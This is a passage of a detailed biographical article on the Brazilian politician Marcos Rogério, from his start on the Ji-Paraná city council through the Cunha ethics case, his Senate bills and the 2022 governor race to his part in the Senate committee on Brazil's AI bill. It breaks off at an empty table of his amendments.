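# Marcos Rogério: political career from Ji-Paraná to the Senate and the governorship of Rondônia

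## From Ji-Paraná to the Chamber of Deputies and the 2018 Senate election

Marcos Rogério da Silva Brito (born 1978) is a Brazilian politician from Ji-Paraná, in the Amazonian state of Rondônia. He served on the city council there and in the Chamber of Deputies before entering the Federal Senate in 2019. On 4 October 2026 he won the state's governorship without a runoff (Rondônia Dinâmica, *Marcos Rogério é eleito governador de Rondônia no primeiro turno*, 2026).

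Brazilians use his two given names, as they do with many politicians; Rogério is not a surname.

### Rondônia and the Congress in Brasília

Rondônia lies in the west of the Brazilian Amazon, on the border with Bolivia. The federal government created it in 1943 from parts of Amazonas and Mato Grosso, as a territory called Guaporé. It became a state only in the early 1980s, while settlers from the south were coming up the BR-364 highway to clear land for farms. Ji-Paraná, on that highway in the middle of the state, is the second-largest city after the capital, Porto Velho. TRE-RO's *Resultado da totalização* (2021), the regional electoral court's official count for the 2018 election, lists 1,175,133 registered voters in the state, less than one per cent of Brazil's total.

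Rondônia has a larger share of the seats in Congress than of Brazil's population. Every state elects three senators, whatever its population. They serve eight-year terms, with one seat per state up for election at one election and two at the next. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, has 513 members who serve four-year terms, and Rondônia has eight of them, the minimum for any state.

Deputies are elected by proportional representation. Voters choose a candidate, but their votes count first for the candidate's party or (until 2018) coalition. Officials divide the state's valid votes by its number of seats to get a quotient, which in Rondônia in 2018 was about 97,900 (783,305 votes for eight seats). A party or coalition wins a seat for each time its total reaches the quotient, and a further calculation distributes the remaining seats. Each list's seats go to its candidates with the most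 votes. Very few candidates reach the quotient alone. After the 2010 election, Congresso em Foco's *Só 35 deputados se elegeram com seus votos* put the number at 35 of the country's 513 deputies, with the rest needing their colleagues' votes.

The next candidates on the list are the alternates (*suplentes*). When a deputy takes leave, joins a cabinet, dies or loses the seat, the first alternate takes the seat, however little of the term is left. Congresso em Foco's *Chega a 34 os deputados com um mês de mandato* counted 34 people who became deputies for a single month, including the former footballer Marcelinho Carioca. Senators run with two named alternates on the same ticket.

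Much of Marcos Rogério's career depends on the role of rapporteur (*relator*), the legislator whom a committee's chair picks to study a bill or a disciplinary complaint. The rapporteur takes evidence, rules on the changes that colleagues propose and writes the text on which they vote. Others may file a rival text, but the committee votes on the rapporteur's first. A junior member with the right assignment can therefore have considerable influence for a few months.

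Deputies are loosely tied to their parties. Because votes count for the party, the courts have since 2007 treated a deputy's seat as belonging to the party, and a deputy who leaves without good cause can lose it. Members therefore wait for an exception and then switch in large numbers. The founding of new parties in 2013 provided one, and Congresso em Foco's *Troca troca envolve um em cada dez no Congresso* found that a tenth of members were changing parties. A constitutional amendment provided another in 2016, and Marcos Rogério changed parties that year.

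### Radio, the city council and a late arrival in the Chamber

He came from a farming background and became known through broadcasting. In Rondônia Dinâmica's *#03* (2026), a campaign interview, he discussed this background, his time in radio and his start on the Ji-Paraná council. He also worked as a journalist for Rede Globo, Brazil's largest television network. EveryPolitician, a database of legislators, lists his place of study as the Lutheran University of Brazil, a private institution with a campus in Ji-Paraná. Being known from radio or television probably helps a candidate in Rondônia, a state of small towns along a highway.

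In 2007 he joined the Democratic Labour Party (PDT), a centre-left party in President Lula's governing coalition. He won a council seat in the 2008 municipal election and took it up on 1 January 2009. In Brazilian municipal politics, the choice of party often has more to do with local alliances than with doctrine, which may explain why a later ally of Jair Bolsonaro began in the PDT.

Marcos Rogério belongs to the Assembly of God, Brazil's largest Pentecostal denomination, and Rondônia has one of the country's highest shares of evangelicals. Rondoniaovivo's *FILHO DE RONDÔNIA* (2026), a profile from election night, lists his ties to evangelicals among the main features of his career. In June 2016 he told an evangelical news site that it was an honour to be called a conservative.

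Biographies disagree on when he entered the Chamber. Some say he took his seat on 1 February 2011, the day the legislature opened, and others say 17 November of that year. November is the better date, because his term on the Ji-Paraná council ran until that day. A November start means he filled a seat that someone else had left or lost, rather than covering a colleague's short leave, since he then served without a break until the legislature ended.

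In October 2014 he won a full term. When the new Chamber met in February 2015, it chose Eduardo Cunha, a deputy from Rio de Janeiro, as its president.

### The case against Eduardo Cunha

Cunha belonged to the PMDB, the big centrist party of Vice-President Michel Temer. As president of the Chamber he controlled its agenda, and he alone decided whether a request to impeach the president of the Republic went forward. Police and prosecutors were investigating a bribery scandal centred on Petrobras, the state oil company, in Operation Lava Jato ("car wash"). In March 2015 Cunha denied to the Chamber's committee of inquiry into Petrobras that he had undeclared accounts abroad. Swiss prosecutors later sent Brazil documents on accounts that they linked to him.

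Two left-wing parties, PSOL and Rede, filed a complaint against Cunha on 13 October 2015. *Representação n° 01, de 2015*, Rogério's opinion on the case, sets out their two accusations. The first was that Cunha had taken improper advantages, as federal prosecutors alleged when they charged him in the Supreme Court with corruption and money laundering. The second was that he had made false statements to the Petrobras inquiry.

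Such a complaint goes to the Ethics Council, a body of 21 deputies whose president votes only to break a tie. The council rules first on whether to open a case and then, after hearing evidence, on the penalty. Only the full house can take away a seat, which requires an absolute majority of 257 votes.

Marcos Rogério replaced the original rapporteur, Fausto Pinato of the PRB. Pinato had already supported proceeding with the case when the Chamber's vice-president, Waldir Maranhão, ordered the council to dismiss him. Pinato's party had belonged to the same parliamentary bloc as Cunha's, and the ethics code bars a rapporteur from the accused member's bloc. The council's president, José Carlos Araújo, then chose Marcos Rogério, who was still in the PDT. According to Congresso em Foco's *Deputado do PDT é o novo relator do caso Cunha no Conselho*, the council never voted on the change.

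Cunha's friends may have wanted a softer rapporteur, but Marcos Rogério kept Pinato's opinion and added a supplement to it. The council approved it by 11 votes to 9 on 15 December 2015, after seven sessions. Congresso em Foco's *Conselho de Ética admite processo contra Cunha* reported that Cunha would have ten working days to present a defence. The Chamber's stenographers noted an uproar in the room (Câmara dos Deputados, 2015).

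Maranhão annulled that vote on the ground that the council had refused members time to study the new rapporteur's text, and the council took up the same preliminary opinion again on 1 March 2016. There was another uproar, and the sitting was suspended (Câmara dos Deputados, 2016). After midnight the opinion passed again, this time by 11 to 10, with Araújo breaking the tie. To win the last vote he needed, Marcos Rogério had dropped the charge of improper advantages and kept the one about false statements.

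That concession narrowed the case and made it easier to prove. Showing that Cunha had lied to the inquiry required evidence only that the accounts existed and that he had denied them, whereas a bribery finding would have required showing who paid and for what.

On 5 May the Supreme Court unanimously suspended Cunha from the presidency of the Chamber. Marcos Rogério was by then close to writing his final opinion. In Congresso em Foco's *Relator do Conselho de Ética quer antecipar parecer sobre Cunha*, he told reporters that he did not know whether to keep to the Swiss accounts or add new evidence, since more kept turning up, and that he would have to warn the defence if he added any. He also gave the defence five extra working days to argue its side. Cunha's lawyer, Marcelo Nobre, called this "absurd" because the Chamber's rules provided for no such period, Congresso em Foco reported. A defence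 lawyer would not normally object to extra time, but Cunha's side was fighting largely over procedure, and any irregular step might later serve as grounds for an appeal.

Marcos Rogério read out his opinion on 1 June. He found that Cunha had breached parliamentary decorum and asked for the heaviest penalty, loss of the seat. The room applauded, and Congresso em Foco described Marcos Rogério as overcome with emotion afterwards.

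Two more weeks passed before the vote. João Carlos Bacelar, a deputy from Bahia, filed a rival text proposing a three-month suspension instead of removal. On 7 June Marcos Rogério asked for a postponement to study it, according to Congresso em Foco, and the next day he announced he was keeping his recommendation. The council approved it on 14 June, again by 11 votes to 9. Nascimento's *In Brazil, ethics committee recommends to remove Cunha from Congress* (2016) included a photograph of the winning side celebrating. The council had spent more than seven months on the case, according to Congresso em Foco.

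Cunha appealed to the Chamber's committee on the constitution and justice one minute before the deadline. According to Brasil de Fato's *Cunha entra com recurso na CCJ contra decisão do Conselho de Ética* (2016), he argued that the council had curtailed his defence, and in particular that the change of rapporteur should have given him a new chance to answer the complaint. (The article dates that change to February, which the December vote rules out.) Ronaldo Fonseca, the committee's rapporteur, accepted the appeal in part in a 69-page opinion. He objected that council members had voted aloud at the microphone, one after another, and according to Congresso em Foco's *Caso Cunha relator defende nova votação no Conselho de Ética*, he proposed that the council vote again. In July the committee rejected his opinion by a wide margin, which sent the case to the floor.

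Marcos Rogério defended his opinion before the full Chamber on 12 September 2016. According to Congresso em Foco, he said that bank statements, witness testimony and papers from the Swiss prosecutors proved that Cunha held an account and assets abroad. The deputies removed Cunha by 450 votes to 10, with nine abstentions, eleven months after the complaint.

The margin of the floor vote makes everyone who took part look better than they should. By September the Supreme Court had long since suspended Cunha, he had resigned the presidency of the Chamber, and few deputies had anything to gain by supporting him. The risk was in the council, where the case survived three times by one or two votes while Cunha's allies could still annul a decision or dismiss a rapporteur. If Marcos Rogério deserves particular credit, it is for his work there, including his decision to give up the bribery charge when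 he lacked the votes to keep it.

### From PDT to DEM

Marcos Rogério changed parties while handling the Cunha case. He was in PDT when he took it on in December 2015 and in the Democrats (DEM), a centre-right party, by the time he finished it in June 2016. He almost certainly switched during the thirty-day window opened by Constitutional Amendment 91, which let deputies leave their parties and keep their seats, since any other route would have put his seat at risk. The window closed on 19 March 2016, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Líder do Pros leva bancada para o PHS*. Seventy deputies, nearly one in seven, used it, according to the same outlet's *Setenta deputados trocaram de partido em 30 dias*.

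Marcos Rogério's most likely motive for moving from PDT to DEM was the impeachment of President Dilma Rousseff, though this is inferred from the timing. PDT had a minister in her cabinet, and its leadership instructed its deputies to vote against impeachment. DEM had opposed her Workers' Party for years and wanted her removed. The Chamber was to vote in April, four weeks after the window for switching parties closed, so a PDT deputy who meant to vote for impeachment had good reason to leave in March. By June he welcomed being called a conservative, and the views he was expressing also fitted DEM much better.

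The move to DEM carried a risk for the Cunha case. DEM had belonged to the same bloc as Cunha's party, so the objection that led to Pinato's removal now appeared to apply to Marcos Rogério as well. Cunha's attempts to have him taken off the case failed.

### Impeachment, labour reform and the charge against Temer

On 17 April 2016 Marcos Rogério voted to send Rousseff to trial in the Senate over her handling of the federal budget. The motion needed 342 votes and passed by 367 to 137. Cunha, whom Marcos Rogério was investigating as rapporteur, had accepted the impeachment request in December and presided over the session. Both men wanted the motion to pass, but Marcos Rogério's vote for impeachment did not contradict his vote against Cunha. Many deputies that spring were hostile to the government and also embarrassed by Cunha.

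The Senate removed Rousseff at the end of August, and Temer, who had been acting president since May, served out her term with DEM in his cabinet. In April 2017 Marcos Rogério supported the government's main economic measure of that year, a labour reform that let agreements between employers and unions override parts of the labour code. The Chamber passed it by 296 votes to 177.

A few months later he voted against the government. The prosecutor-general had charged Temer with corruption, and under the constitution the Supreme Court could try a sitting president only if two thirds of the Chamber agreed. On 2 August 2017, 263 deputies voted to block the case and 227 voted to let it proceed. Marcos Rogério was one of the 227, although his party held a ministry under Temer. Together with the Cunha case, the vote gave him a fairly consistent position on corruption charges, at least against PMDB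 politicians. It also suited him politically, because Temer was deeply unpopular and Marcos Rogério would soon need votes from the whole state.

### The 2018 Senate race

In October 2018 two of Rondônia's three Senate seats were up for election. Valdir Raupp of the MDB (the PMDB had gone back to its older name) and Ivo Cassol of the PP, a right-of-centre party, held the seats. In a poll kept by CESOP, a public-opinion archive at the University of Campinas, interviewers asked 812 voters for a name without showing them a list. The answers included Raupp, Marcos Rogério, the farmer Jaime Bagattoli and Confúcio Moura, who had governed the state from 2011 until he stepped down in April 2018.

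Marcos Rogério finished first, with 324,939 votes. Moura won the other seat for the MDB, and Raupp lost his. Each voter could choose two different candidates. Marcos Rogério received about 24 per cent of the 1,350,564 valid Senate votes, and roughly 36 per cent of the 912,914 people who turned out voted for him. About a quarter of all Senate votes were blank or spoiled.

Bolsonaro won the presidency that month, and a local commentary, Rondônia no Ar's *Políticas públicas devem estar acima de qualquer interesse mesquinho*, called the Bolsonaro phenomenon fundamental to that year's results in the state, above all to the election of Marcos Rocha, a colonel from Bolsonaro's party, as governor. The Senate race fits that account less well, because Bagattoli, the candidate of Bolsonaro's party, lost, while Moura, a former governor from the old political centre, won a seat. Marcos Rogério, a conservative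 evangelical who had voted to impeach Rousseff, could no doubt appeal to Bolsonaro's voters, but he also had seven years in the Chamber behind him and had been the rapporteur in the Cunha case. The vote totals don't show how much each of these helped him.

He was one of six new evangelical senators elected in 2018. The 54 winners took the oath on 1 February 2019, as Congresso em Foco reported in *Senado dá posse ao senador mais jovem da história e outros 53*. His eight-year term began that day. Some online biographies wrongly date his Senate seat from 2011, when he was still a councillor and then became a deputy.

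## Senator, ally of Bolsonaro and first run for governor, 2019 to 2022

Less than three weeks after taking his Senate seat, Marcos Rogério was chairing the Infrastructure Committee, a permanent committee that covers energy, transport, mining and communications works. He held the post through 2019 and 2020. A chairman can name himself rapporteur, and on 20 February 2019 Marcos Rogério took over the report on PLS 232/2016, a bill that would change how Brazilians buy electricity, according to the official record of its passage, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei do Senado n° 232, de 2016* (2016).

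One of his other priorities was a new legal framework for railways. In February 2020, he told the committee that it had enormous potential to attract investment (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2020).

### The electricity bill

Most Brazilians buy power at a regulated price from the distribution company whose wires reach their building. Large users can choose their supplier in the "free market". In 2019, customers with a load of 3,000 kilowatts (kW) or more could buy from any supplier, while those between 500 and 3,000 kW could buy only from small hydroelectric, wind, solar and biomass plants. Everyone else had to buy from their distributor. Cássio Cunha Lima, a senator from Paraíba, had introduced the bill in 2016 to open the market in stages. Distributors would still deliver the electricity, but customers would choose who sold it. *Consumidores poderão escolher fornecedores de energia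 a partir de 2027* (Jeronymo, 2026) compares this to choosing a telephone company.

The hard part is deciding who pays for the change. Distributors sign long contracts, some at high prices, with power stations on behalf of their captive customers. If those customers leave, the distributor may have to sell surplus energy at a loss, and under the old rules the customers who stayed would bear that loss. Buyers in the 500 to 3,000 kW bracket also got a discount on network charges, which other customers, most of them captive, paid for through a sector fund. If Congress had simply let more people into that bracket, more would have collected the discount and fewer would have remained to pay for it.

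Tasso Jereissati, a senator from Ceará, had already rewritten the bill to deal with both problems, and two committees approved his version in November 2018. It spread the distributors' losses over all customers, including those who left, and replaced the discount for new plants with a payment for environmental benefits. Marcos Rogério's report, *Parecer* (2019), which he presented in October 2019 after four public hearings, endorses 28 measures from Jereissati's text and lists 25 changes of his own.

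Marcos Rogério's changes shortened the wait for homes and small shops to enter the market, and let them enter earlier by pooling their demand, for instance through a cooperative. He made prepaid electricity voluntary, whereas Jereissati's version would have imposed it on people who repeatedly failed to pay. He also required distributors to try every other way of shedding surplus energy before passing on the loss.

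Other changes helped generators. Rogério adopted new terms for renewing the permits of small hydroelectric plants and a transition period for the old discount, both from amendments by Eduardo Gomes, a senator from Tocantins. A new wind or solar project would still get the discount if its owner applied within 18 months of the law and had the project fully running within 48 months of receiving the permit.

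His October text set this timetable. The dates in the last column are based on the law taking effect in July 2020, the assumption used in *PLS 232/2016* (2019), a summary by the energy traders' association Abraceel.

| Months after the law | Who could choose any supplier | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | Loads of 2,000 kW or more | January 2022 |
| 30 | Loads of 1,000 kW or more | January 2023 |
| 42 | Loads of 500 kW or more | January 2024 |
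| 54 | Loads of 300 kW or more | January 2025 |
| 66 | Everyone connected at 2.3 kilovolts or above | January 2026 |
| 78 | Everyone, including households | January 2027 |

He revised the text three more times before the vote, so the timetable may have moved again. One revision shows the pressure a rapporteur faces. In October he had raised to 5,000 kW the minimum load at which a company could count as producing its own power and so pay lower sector charges, arguing that this protected everyone else. Marcos Rogério's first set of corrections, the *Complementação de Voto* (2019), restored the minimum to 3,000 kW because the higher figure might penalise companies that had invested in good faith under the existing rule.

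The committee approved his text on 3 March 2020, at a meeting that the minister of mines and energy attended, and confirmed it a week later. Teixeira (2020) wrote in *PLS 232*, a trade press article, that the vote gave the sector new impetus, though much would depend on the regulations. The committee's decision was final unless enough senators appealed for a floor vote. Jean Paul Prates of the Workers' Party filed an appeal on 20 March, and the bill stalled for almost eleven months until he withdrew it.

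In February 2021 the bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where it became PL 414/2021 and stalled. Idec's *Projeto de Lei 414/2021* (2021), a presentation by a consumer-protection institute, called for quick approval that September. Congress instead opened the market through Law 15.269 of November 2025. The law began as a Lula government measure, but Mayer Brown's *Novo Guia da Reforma do Setor Elétrico* (2025) lists PL 414 among the texts whose themes the law took up. Small businesses will be able to choose a supplier from 25 November 2027 and households a year later, according to Petronotícias' *Governo assina decreto com regulamentação para abertura do mercado livre*. The date for households is nearly two years later than the one in the table.

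The new rules also provide for a supplier of last resort, which serves customers whose chosen company fails. Marcos Rogério had included a requirement for the government to regulate such a supplier in his 2019 text. He can reasonably claim some credit for the reform, though Jereissati probably deserves more.

### Leader of the DEM senators and the sale of Eletrobras

On 1 February 2021 the Senate elected Rodrigo Pacheco, the leader of DEM in the chamber, as its president. Marcos Rogério succeeded him as party leader that day, according to WordDisk's *Marcos Rogério da Silva Brito*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. He was also a deputy leader of the Bolsonaro government in the Senate, which meant rounding up votes for its bills and defending it in debate.

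In May he became the Senate's rapporteur on the privatisation of Eletrobras, the federal power company. The government had used a provisional measure, a decree that has the force of law immediately but would lapse unless Congress approved it by 22 June. Cristaldo's *Câmara aprova texto-base da MP de privatização da Eletrobras* explained that Eletrobras would issue new shares and the federal government would lose its controlling vote. The Chamber had already passed the measure by 313 votes to 166.

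Much of the argument was about the deputies' additions. Brazilians call these *jabutis*, tortoises, from the saying that a tortoise in a tree did not climb there by itself. The main ones required contracts for gas-fired power stations in regions named in the law, some far from any pipeline; reserved a share of future energy auctions for small hydroelectric plants; and extended contracts under an older subsidy scheme for renewables. Congresso em Foco reported that Marcos Rogério kept the three most criticised additions in his first version, which he filed on 16 June, more than an hour after the sitting had begun. By the following afternoon he had produced two more versions, and the gas requirement had grown from 6,000 to 8,000 megawatts.

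The Senate passed the third version, Marcos Rogério's *Parecer* (2021), by 42 votes to 37 on 17 June. According to Congresso em Foco, the opposition, independents and the government's own supporters criticized it, and the leaders of two parties spoke of going to the Supreme Court.

Jornal do Tocantins reported that industrial consumers put the cost of the Senate's additions at R$15 billion, on top of R$41 billion for the Chamber's, and said the report made a bad text worse. The government and the gas sector replied that consumers would gain overall. Pacheco argued that privatisation mattered for the economic recovery, according to Congresso em Foco. The measure had to return to the Chamber, where one deputy said eight of the ten specialists he had consulted expected tariffs to rise, Brasil de Fato reported. The Chamber's rapporteur, also from DEM, advised rejecting at least five of the Senate's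 28 amendments. The deputies approved the measure by 258 votes to 136 on 21 June, a day before it would have lapsed. Bolsonaro signed it in July, and the government completed the sale in June 2022.

This text is hard to reconcile with Marcos Rogério's 2019 text on PLS 232, in which he wrote that reserved markets and subsidies were no longer acceptable because they distorted the economy and made the poor pay for the rich. In 2021 he wrote reserved markets into law. He had a deadline, and the government might well have lost the vote without the senators whose regions stood to get the power stations. This explains why he kept the provisions the Chamber had sent, but it is a weaker excuse for adding to them.

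### The pandemic inquiry

While working on Eletrobras, Marcos Rogério also sat on the Senate's committee of inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, which began work at the end of April 2021. Omar Aziz, a senator from Amazonas, chaired it, and Renan Calheiros of Alagoas was rapporteur. Seven of the eleven members were government critics or independents. Marcos Rogério belonged to the minority of four and did much of the speaking for it. By May, Congresso em Foco was calling him practically the government's lawyer.

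One of his lines of defence concerned chloroquine, the malaria drug that Bolsonaro promoted against Covid-19. Brasil de Fato reported that when senators pressed the health minister, Marcelo Queiroga, about the drug, Marcos Rogério objected that the committee must not become "the chloroquine inquiry". During the testimony of Queiroga's predecessor, General Eduardo Pazuello, he played a video of state governors defending chloroquine and said afterwards that the opposition was embarrassed. Congresso em Foco noted that the clips came from the start of the pandemic and that he had shown them without context. The early date weakens his point a good deal, because many doctors in early 2020 hoped that chloroquine would work, whereas the complaint against Bolsonaro was that he kept recommending it after trials had found no benefit.

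His broader argument was about who was responsible for what. Two requests had created the inquiry, one from Randolfe Rodrigues on the federal government's conduct and one from Eduardo Girão on federal money sent to states and cities. Government supporters complained that the majority pursued the first and neglected the second. The complaint had some merit, but the majority faced legal limits. Senate rules bar inquiries into matters that belong to the states, and in June a Supreme Court justice suspended the committee's summonses to governors.

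Calheiros read out his report on 20 October. He accused the government of delaying vaccine purchases and promoting useless treatments, and recommended charging Bolsonaro with nine crimes and also charging dozens of other people. Marcos Rogério had been planning a rival report since May, at first with Ciro Nogueira, a senator from Piauí who then left to join Bolsonaro's cabinet. Marcos Rogério filed it alone as his *Voto em Separado* (2021). In it he held the governors responsible for the death toll and argued that the federal government had made immense efforts to send them money, according to Congresso em Foco. In his own dissent, Girão also blamed the governors but held Bolsonaro partly responsible.

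Crusoé's *Senadores governistas apresentam votos em separado contra relatório de Renan* reported that Marcos Rogério, presenting his text, said the government had taken every measure within its powers and could not be accused of failing to act. He also objected to the proposed charges on legal grounds, telling Congresso em Foco that Calheiros had neither set out the facts nor matched them to an offence, and that the committee had no power to judge a president.

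Aziz answered for the majority at the final meeting. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he denied that members had traded names on and off the list, and said they had proposed charges against people ranging from the president to civil servants and businessmen because there were concrete facts. The committee did not claim to judge the president, since an inquiry sends its findings to prosecutors, who decide whether to charge anyone.

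The committee adopted Calheiros's report on 26 October by seven votes to four. By then, six months of televised hearings had made Marcos Rogério one of Bolsonaro's best-known defenders. He had put his hopes in the prosecutor-general, Augusto Aras, whose office asked the Supreme Court in July 2022 to shelve most of the resulting preliminary cases. In September 2025, however, Justice Flávio Dino ordered a police investigation based on the same report.

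### From DEM to the Liberal Party

DEM merged with the PSL, Bolsonaro's party when he won the presidency in 2018, to form União Brasil. The electoral court approved the merger on 8 February 2022. Bolsonaro had left the PSL in 2019 and joined the Liberal Party in November 2021.

Marcos Rogério followed Bolsonaro to the Liberal Party in early 2022. He must have joined by 2 April, because candidates in that October's election needed six months of party membership. The WordDisk entry still lists him under União Brasil, probably because the merger automatically carried DEM's members into the new party. Changing parties was safer for him than in 2016, when he was a deputy, because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that senators, unlike deputies, do not lose their seats by switching.

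His loyalty to Bolsonaro is one likely reason for the move. Another is that he wanted to be governor, but União Brasil already had a candidate in Rondônia, Marcos Rocha, who had won the governorship for the PSL in 2018 and was standing for re-election.

### The 2022 campaign for governor

The Liberal Party confirmed Marcos Rogério's candidacy at a convention in Porto Velho on 5 August 2022. Three small parties, PTB, DC and Brasil 35, supported him, and he said he chose allies who identified with "the project for Rondônia" and with "the national project". His running mate was Flávia Lenzi, a 32-year-old doctor who had led the state's medical union. The party's Senate candidate was Jaime Bagattoli, the farmer who had lost in 2018. A campaign press release published by Rondônia no Ar said Marcos Rogério was running because of the state of health care, public safety, roads and sanitation. He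 argued that Rondônia was rich but its people were getting poorer.

Rocha and the former governor Ivo Cassol stayed away from the first television debate, on 11 August. Marcos Rogério used the debate to present a programme aimed largely at the countryside. He promised small farmers lime for their soil, hours of work by state-owned machinery and a stronger advisory service. He also wanted the state to take charge of regularising land titles so that farmers could get credit, and called for more full-day schools and for roads, water and internet connections in outlying districts. He said he had obtained federal money for every municipality in Rondônia. This account also comes from his press office, as published by Rondônia no Ar.

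Two weeks later he came first among senators in the public vote for the 2022 Prêmio Congresso em Foco, with 63,286 of 493,001 votes, or 12.8 per cent, Congresso em Foco reported. The vote was an open 30-day internet poll, and separate panels of experts and journalists made their own choices. A large online following, such as Bolsonaro's, helps a lot in this kind of poll. His supporters have emphasised the award since. Agência FPA (2025), the news service of the farm caucus in Congress, wrote that the prize had recognised him as Brazil's best senator, without mentioning the poll.

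In the first round, on 2 October, 925,763 people voted, about three quarters of the electorate, and 850,355 cast valid votes for governor, according to TRE-RO's *Relatório Resultado da Totalização* (2022). Rocha received 330,656 of them (38.88 per cent) and Marcos Rogério 315,035 (37.05 per cent). Neither had a majority, so they met in a runoff on 30 October, which Rocha won by 458,370 votes to 415,278 (52.47 per cent to 47.53 per cent).

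Bolsonaro lost the presidency to Lula that day but took about 70 per cent of the vote in Rondônia. Being Bolsonaro's ally did little to set Marcos Rogério apart from Rocha, who was also an ally. Both candidates in the runoff were conservatives, but Rocha had the advantage of already being governor. Rocha gained about 128,000 votes between the rounds, and Marcos Rogério about 100,000. Marcos Rogério's party did better in the Senate race, which Bagattoli had won on 2 October.

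### Leave from the Senate

Marcos Rogério kept his Senate seat after the defeat, since his term ran until early 2027. But six weeks after losing, he went on leave, and his first alternate, Samuel Araújo, took his place.

Dates for this absence vary because he took it in three parts. On 14 December 2022 the Senate approved two requests, one for family health leave from that day to 13 March 2023 (Senado Federal, 2022) and one for leave for private matters from 14 March to 13 April (Senado Federal, 2022). Together they came to 121 days. He probably filed both at once because the constitution allows an alternate to take over only when a leave exceeds 120 days. On 13 April the Senate granted him medical leave, and Araújo stayed on (Senado Federal, 2023).

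Araújo therefore held the seat when Lula took office in January 2023 and when Pacheco beat a Liberal Party candidate in February to win a second term as Senate president. Marcos Rogério was back by 14 June 2023, the date of his first recorded vote that year in Senado Federal's *Votações Nominais* (2023).

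## The Senate's artificial intelligence committee, 2023 to 2024

In August 2023, two months after Marcos Rogério returned from leave, the Senate set up a temporary committee on artificial intelligence, the CTIA. Its main task was Bill 2338, a general law on AI. Rodrigo Pacheco, the Senate's president, had introduced the bill that year, following the work of a panel of jurists.

Senator Carlos Viana of Minas Gerais, a member of Podemos, chaired the committee. The vice-chairman was Marcos Pontes, a former astronaut who had been Bolsonaro's science minister, and the rapporteur was Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins. Pontes and Gomes both belonged to the Liberal Party, so Bolsonaro's allies held two of the three main posts. As rapporteur, Gomes would rule on amendments by Marcos Rogério, who had adopted amendments by Gomes to the electricity bill in 2019.

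Marcos Rogério was an ordinary member of the committee, and it is unclear when he joined. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the minutes of the meeting that approved the bill, lists him as a member. He first appears in the bill's official history, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), on 18 June 2024, when he filed seven amendments. By then the committee had existed for ten months.

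### How the bill sorts AI systems

Bill 2338 imposes heavier duties on AI systems that can do more harm. When Gomes presented his report in June 2024, he gave spelling checkers, spam filters and most video games as examples of uses that need no special rules. The bill bans the use of "excessive risk" systems, which include autonomous weapons and, in the December version, systems designed to produce sexual images of children.

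High-risk systems come in between. Gomes said systems that needed greater care included software that selects students for admission or decides who receives public benefits. Companies may use high-risk systems but have extra duties, such as being transparent about how they manage data and preventing discriminatory bias, according to Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), an article by the Brazilian news outlet Núcleo.

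Regulators, coordinated by the national data protection authority, can add new uses to the high-risk list on grounds that the bill sets out. Industry groups wanted a closed list that only Congress could change. Gomes refused, because new uses of AI appear faster than Congress can legislate and because a company with an unlisted but equally risky product would have an unfair advantage. He agreed, however, to make regulators give fuller reasons for any addition.

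A company trying to avoid the high-risk duties would therefore care about both the initial list and the grounds for adding to it. In June, Gomes had said that the recommendation systems of large platforms were among those that needed greater care. He said they could skew political debate and isolate people in groups that heard only their own ideas.

### Asking for more time

Viana opened the 18 June meeting by complaining that the committee had been trying for three weeks to hear Gomes's report. The committee's mandate ran out in August, and he wanted a vote before the July recess. Marcos Rogério, who had filed several requests about the timetable, asked for more time. He said that AI was not routine business for any parliament and that Europe had already had to revise its rules. Many sectors had brought demands to his office, and he considered them all legitimate. According to the Senado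 Federal transcript, he praised Gomes for not having fallen in love with his own report.

Viana answered that the committee had already held nine hearings, whose participants had proposed 40 amendments, and asked what could justify another 40 or 50. Marcos Rogério said that each senator was free to file his own. Viana replied that if the same sector kept submitting amendments, something was behind it, and that nobody should use dialogue to delay the vote. After Pontes also asked for more hearings, Viana said that the bill did not restrict freedom of opinion and that the subject belonged in other bills.

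Viana had reason to be impatient, but the request for more hearings was only partly a stalling tactic. Pontes, who had chaired most of the earlier hearings, pointed out that those had dealt with Pacheco's original bill and that Gomes's text was substantially different. The committee agreed to five more hearings.

Gomes read out a revised text on 4 July, and Viana put it on the agenda for 9 July. Marcos Rogério began the 9 July meeting with a point of order. He said only six members had signed in on 4 July when Viana granted the committee a period to review the new text, a formal step before a vote. He argued that the review period was void because a Senate committee can take decisions only with a majority of its members present, and that Viana would have to grant it again at a meeting with a quorum. That would have ruled out a vote on 9 July.

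Viana rejected the point of order. He said he had only allowed more time on 4 July, and that the formal review dated from the committee's 18th meeting. The bill's official history dates the review from the 16th meeting, on 18 June, so he may have confused the date with the meeting's number. The ruling had no practical effect, because Viana then announced that there would be no vote that day. He complained that people were making money on social media by crying censorship, and said the Senate was not the place for that kind of circus. Marcos Rogério thanked him for the extra time and objected to the word "circus".

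He then turned to the text, which he said he had read article by article. He argued that AI was the smaller part of the bill, which also dealt with online networks as a whole and with disinformation. This was an exaggeration. Most of Gomes's text covered risk categories, impact assessments, incident reports and the powers of regulators, and the algorithms that platforms use to recommend content are themselves AI. But he was right that a few provisions could affect what people see and say online, which is a separate issue from the safety of, for example, hospital software.

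According to the Senado Federal transcript, his party colleague Izalci Lucas had another worry, that the bill would hold back Brazilian start-ups, and he thought the quarrel over fake news was distracting the committee from this problem. Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party senator from Sergipe, disagreed and called integrity the most important subject in the bill, because people would come to rely on AI for facts, including in scientific work, and would be misled if the systems misstated those facts.

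Marcos Rogério spoke again near the end. He said that AI was "pure" and technical, and that the malice lay in the people who manipulated the algorithms. He described Congress's choice between restricting the technology and concentrating on punishing those who misused it as a political one. Viana had already suggested that if one or two per cent of the text was in doubt, the committee should remove it and save the rest. The committee did much the same in December.

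### The amendments

The CTIA met only once more, for a hearing in September, before Gomes presented a new version on 28 November. At that meeting Viana declared moot two requests that Marcos Rogério had filed in July to postpone the debate and the vote. Marcos Rogério filed his last six amendments on 2 December.

Marcos Rogério filed 17 amendments, according to the bill's official history. Gomes accepted three in full (Nos. 74, 75 and 157) and seven in part, and rejected the other seven. The 17 include No. 76, which the history lists under Marcos Rogério's name but Gomes attributed to Marcos Pontes when reading out his decisions. The table shows the amendments whose subject Gomes explained on 5 December.

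| Amendment | Filed in 2024 | Subject | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
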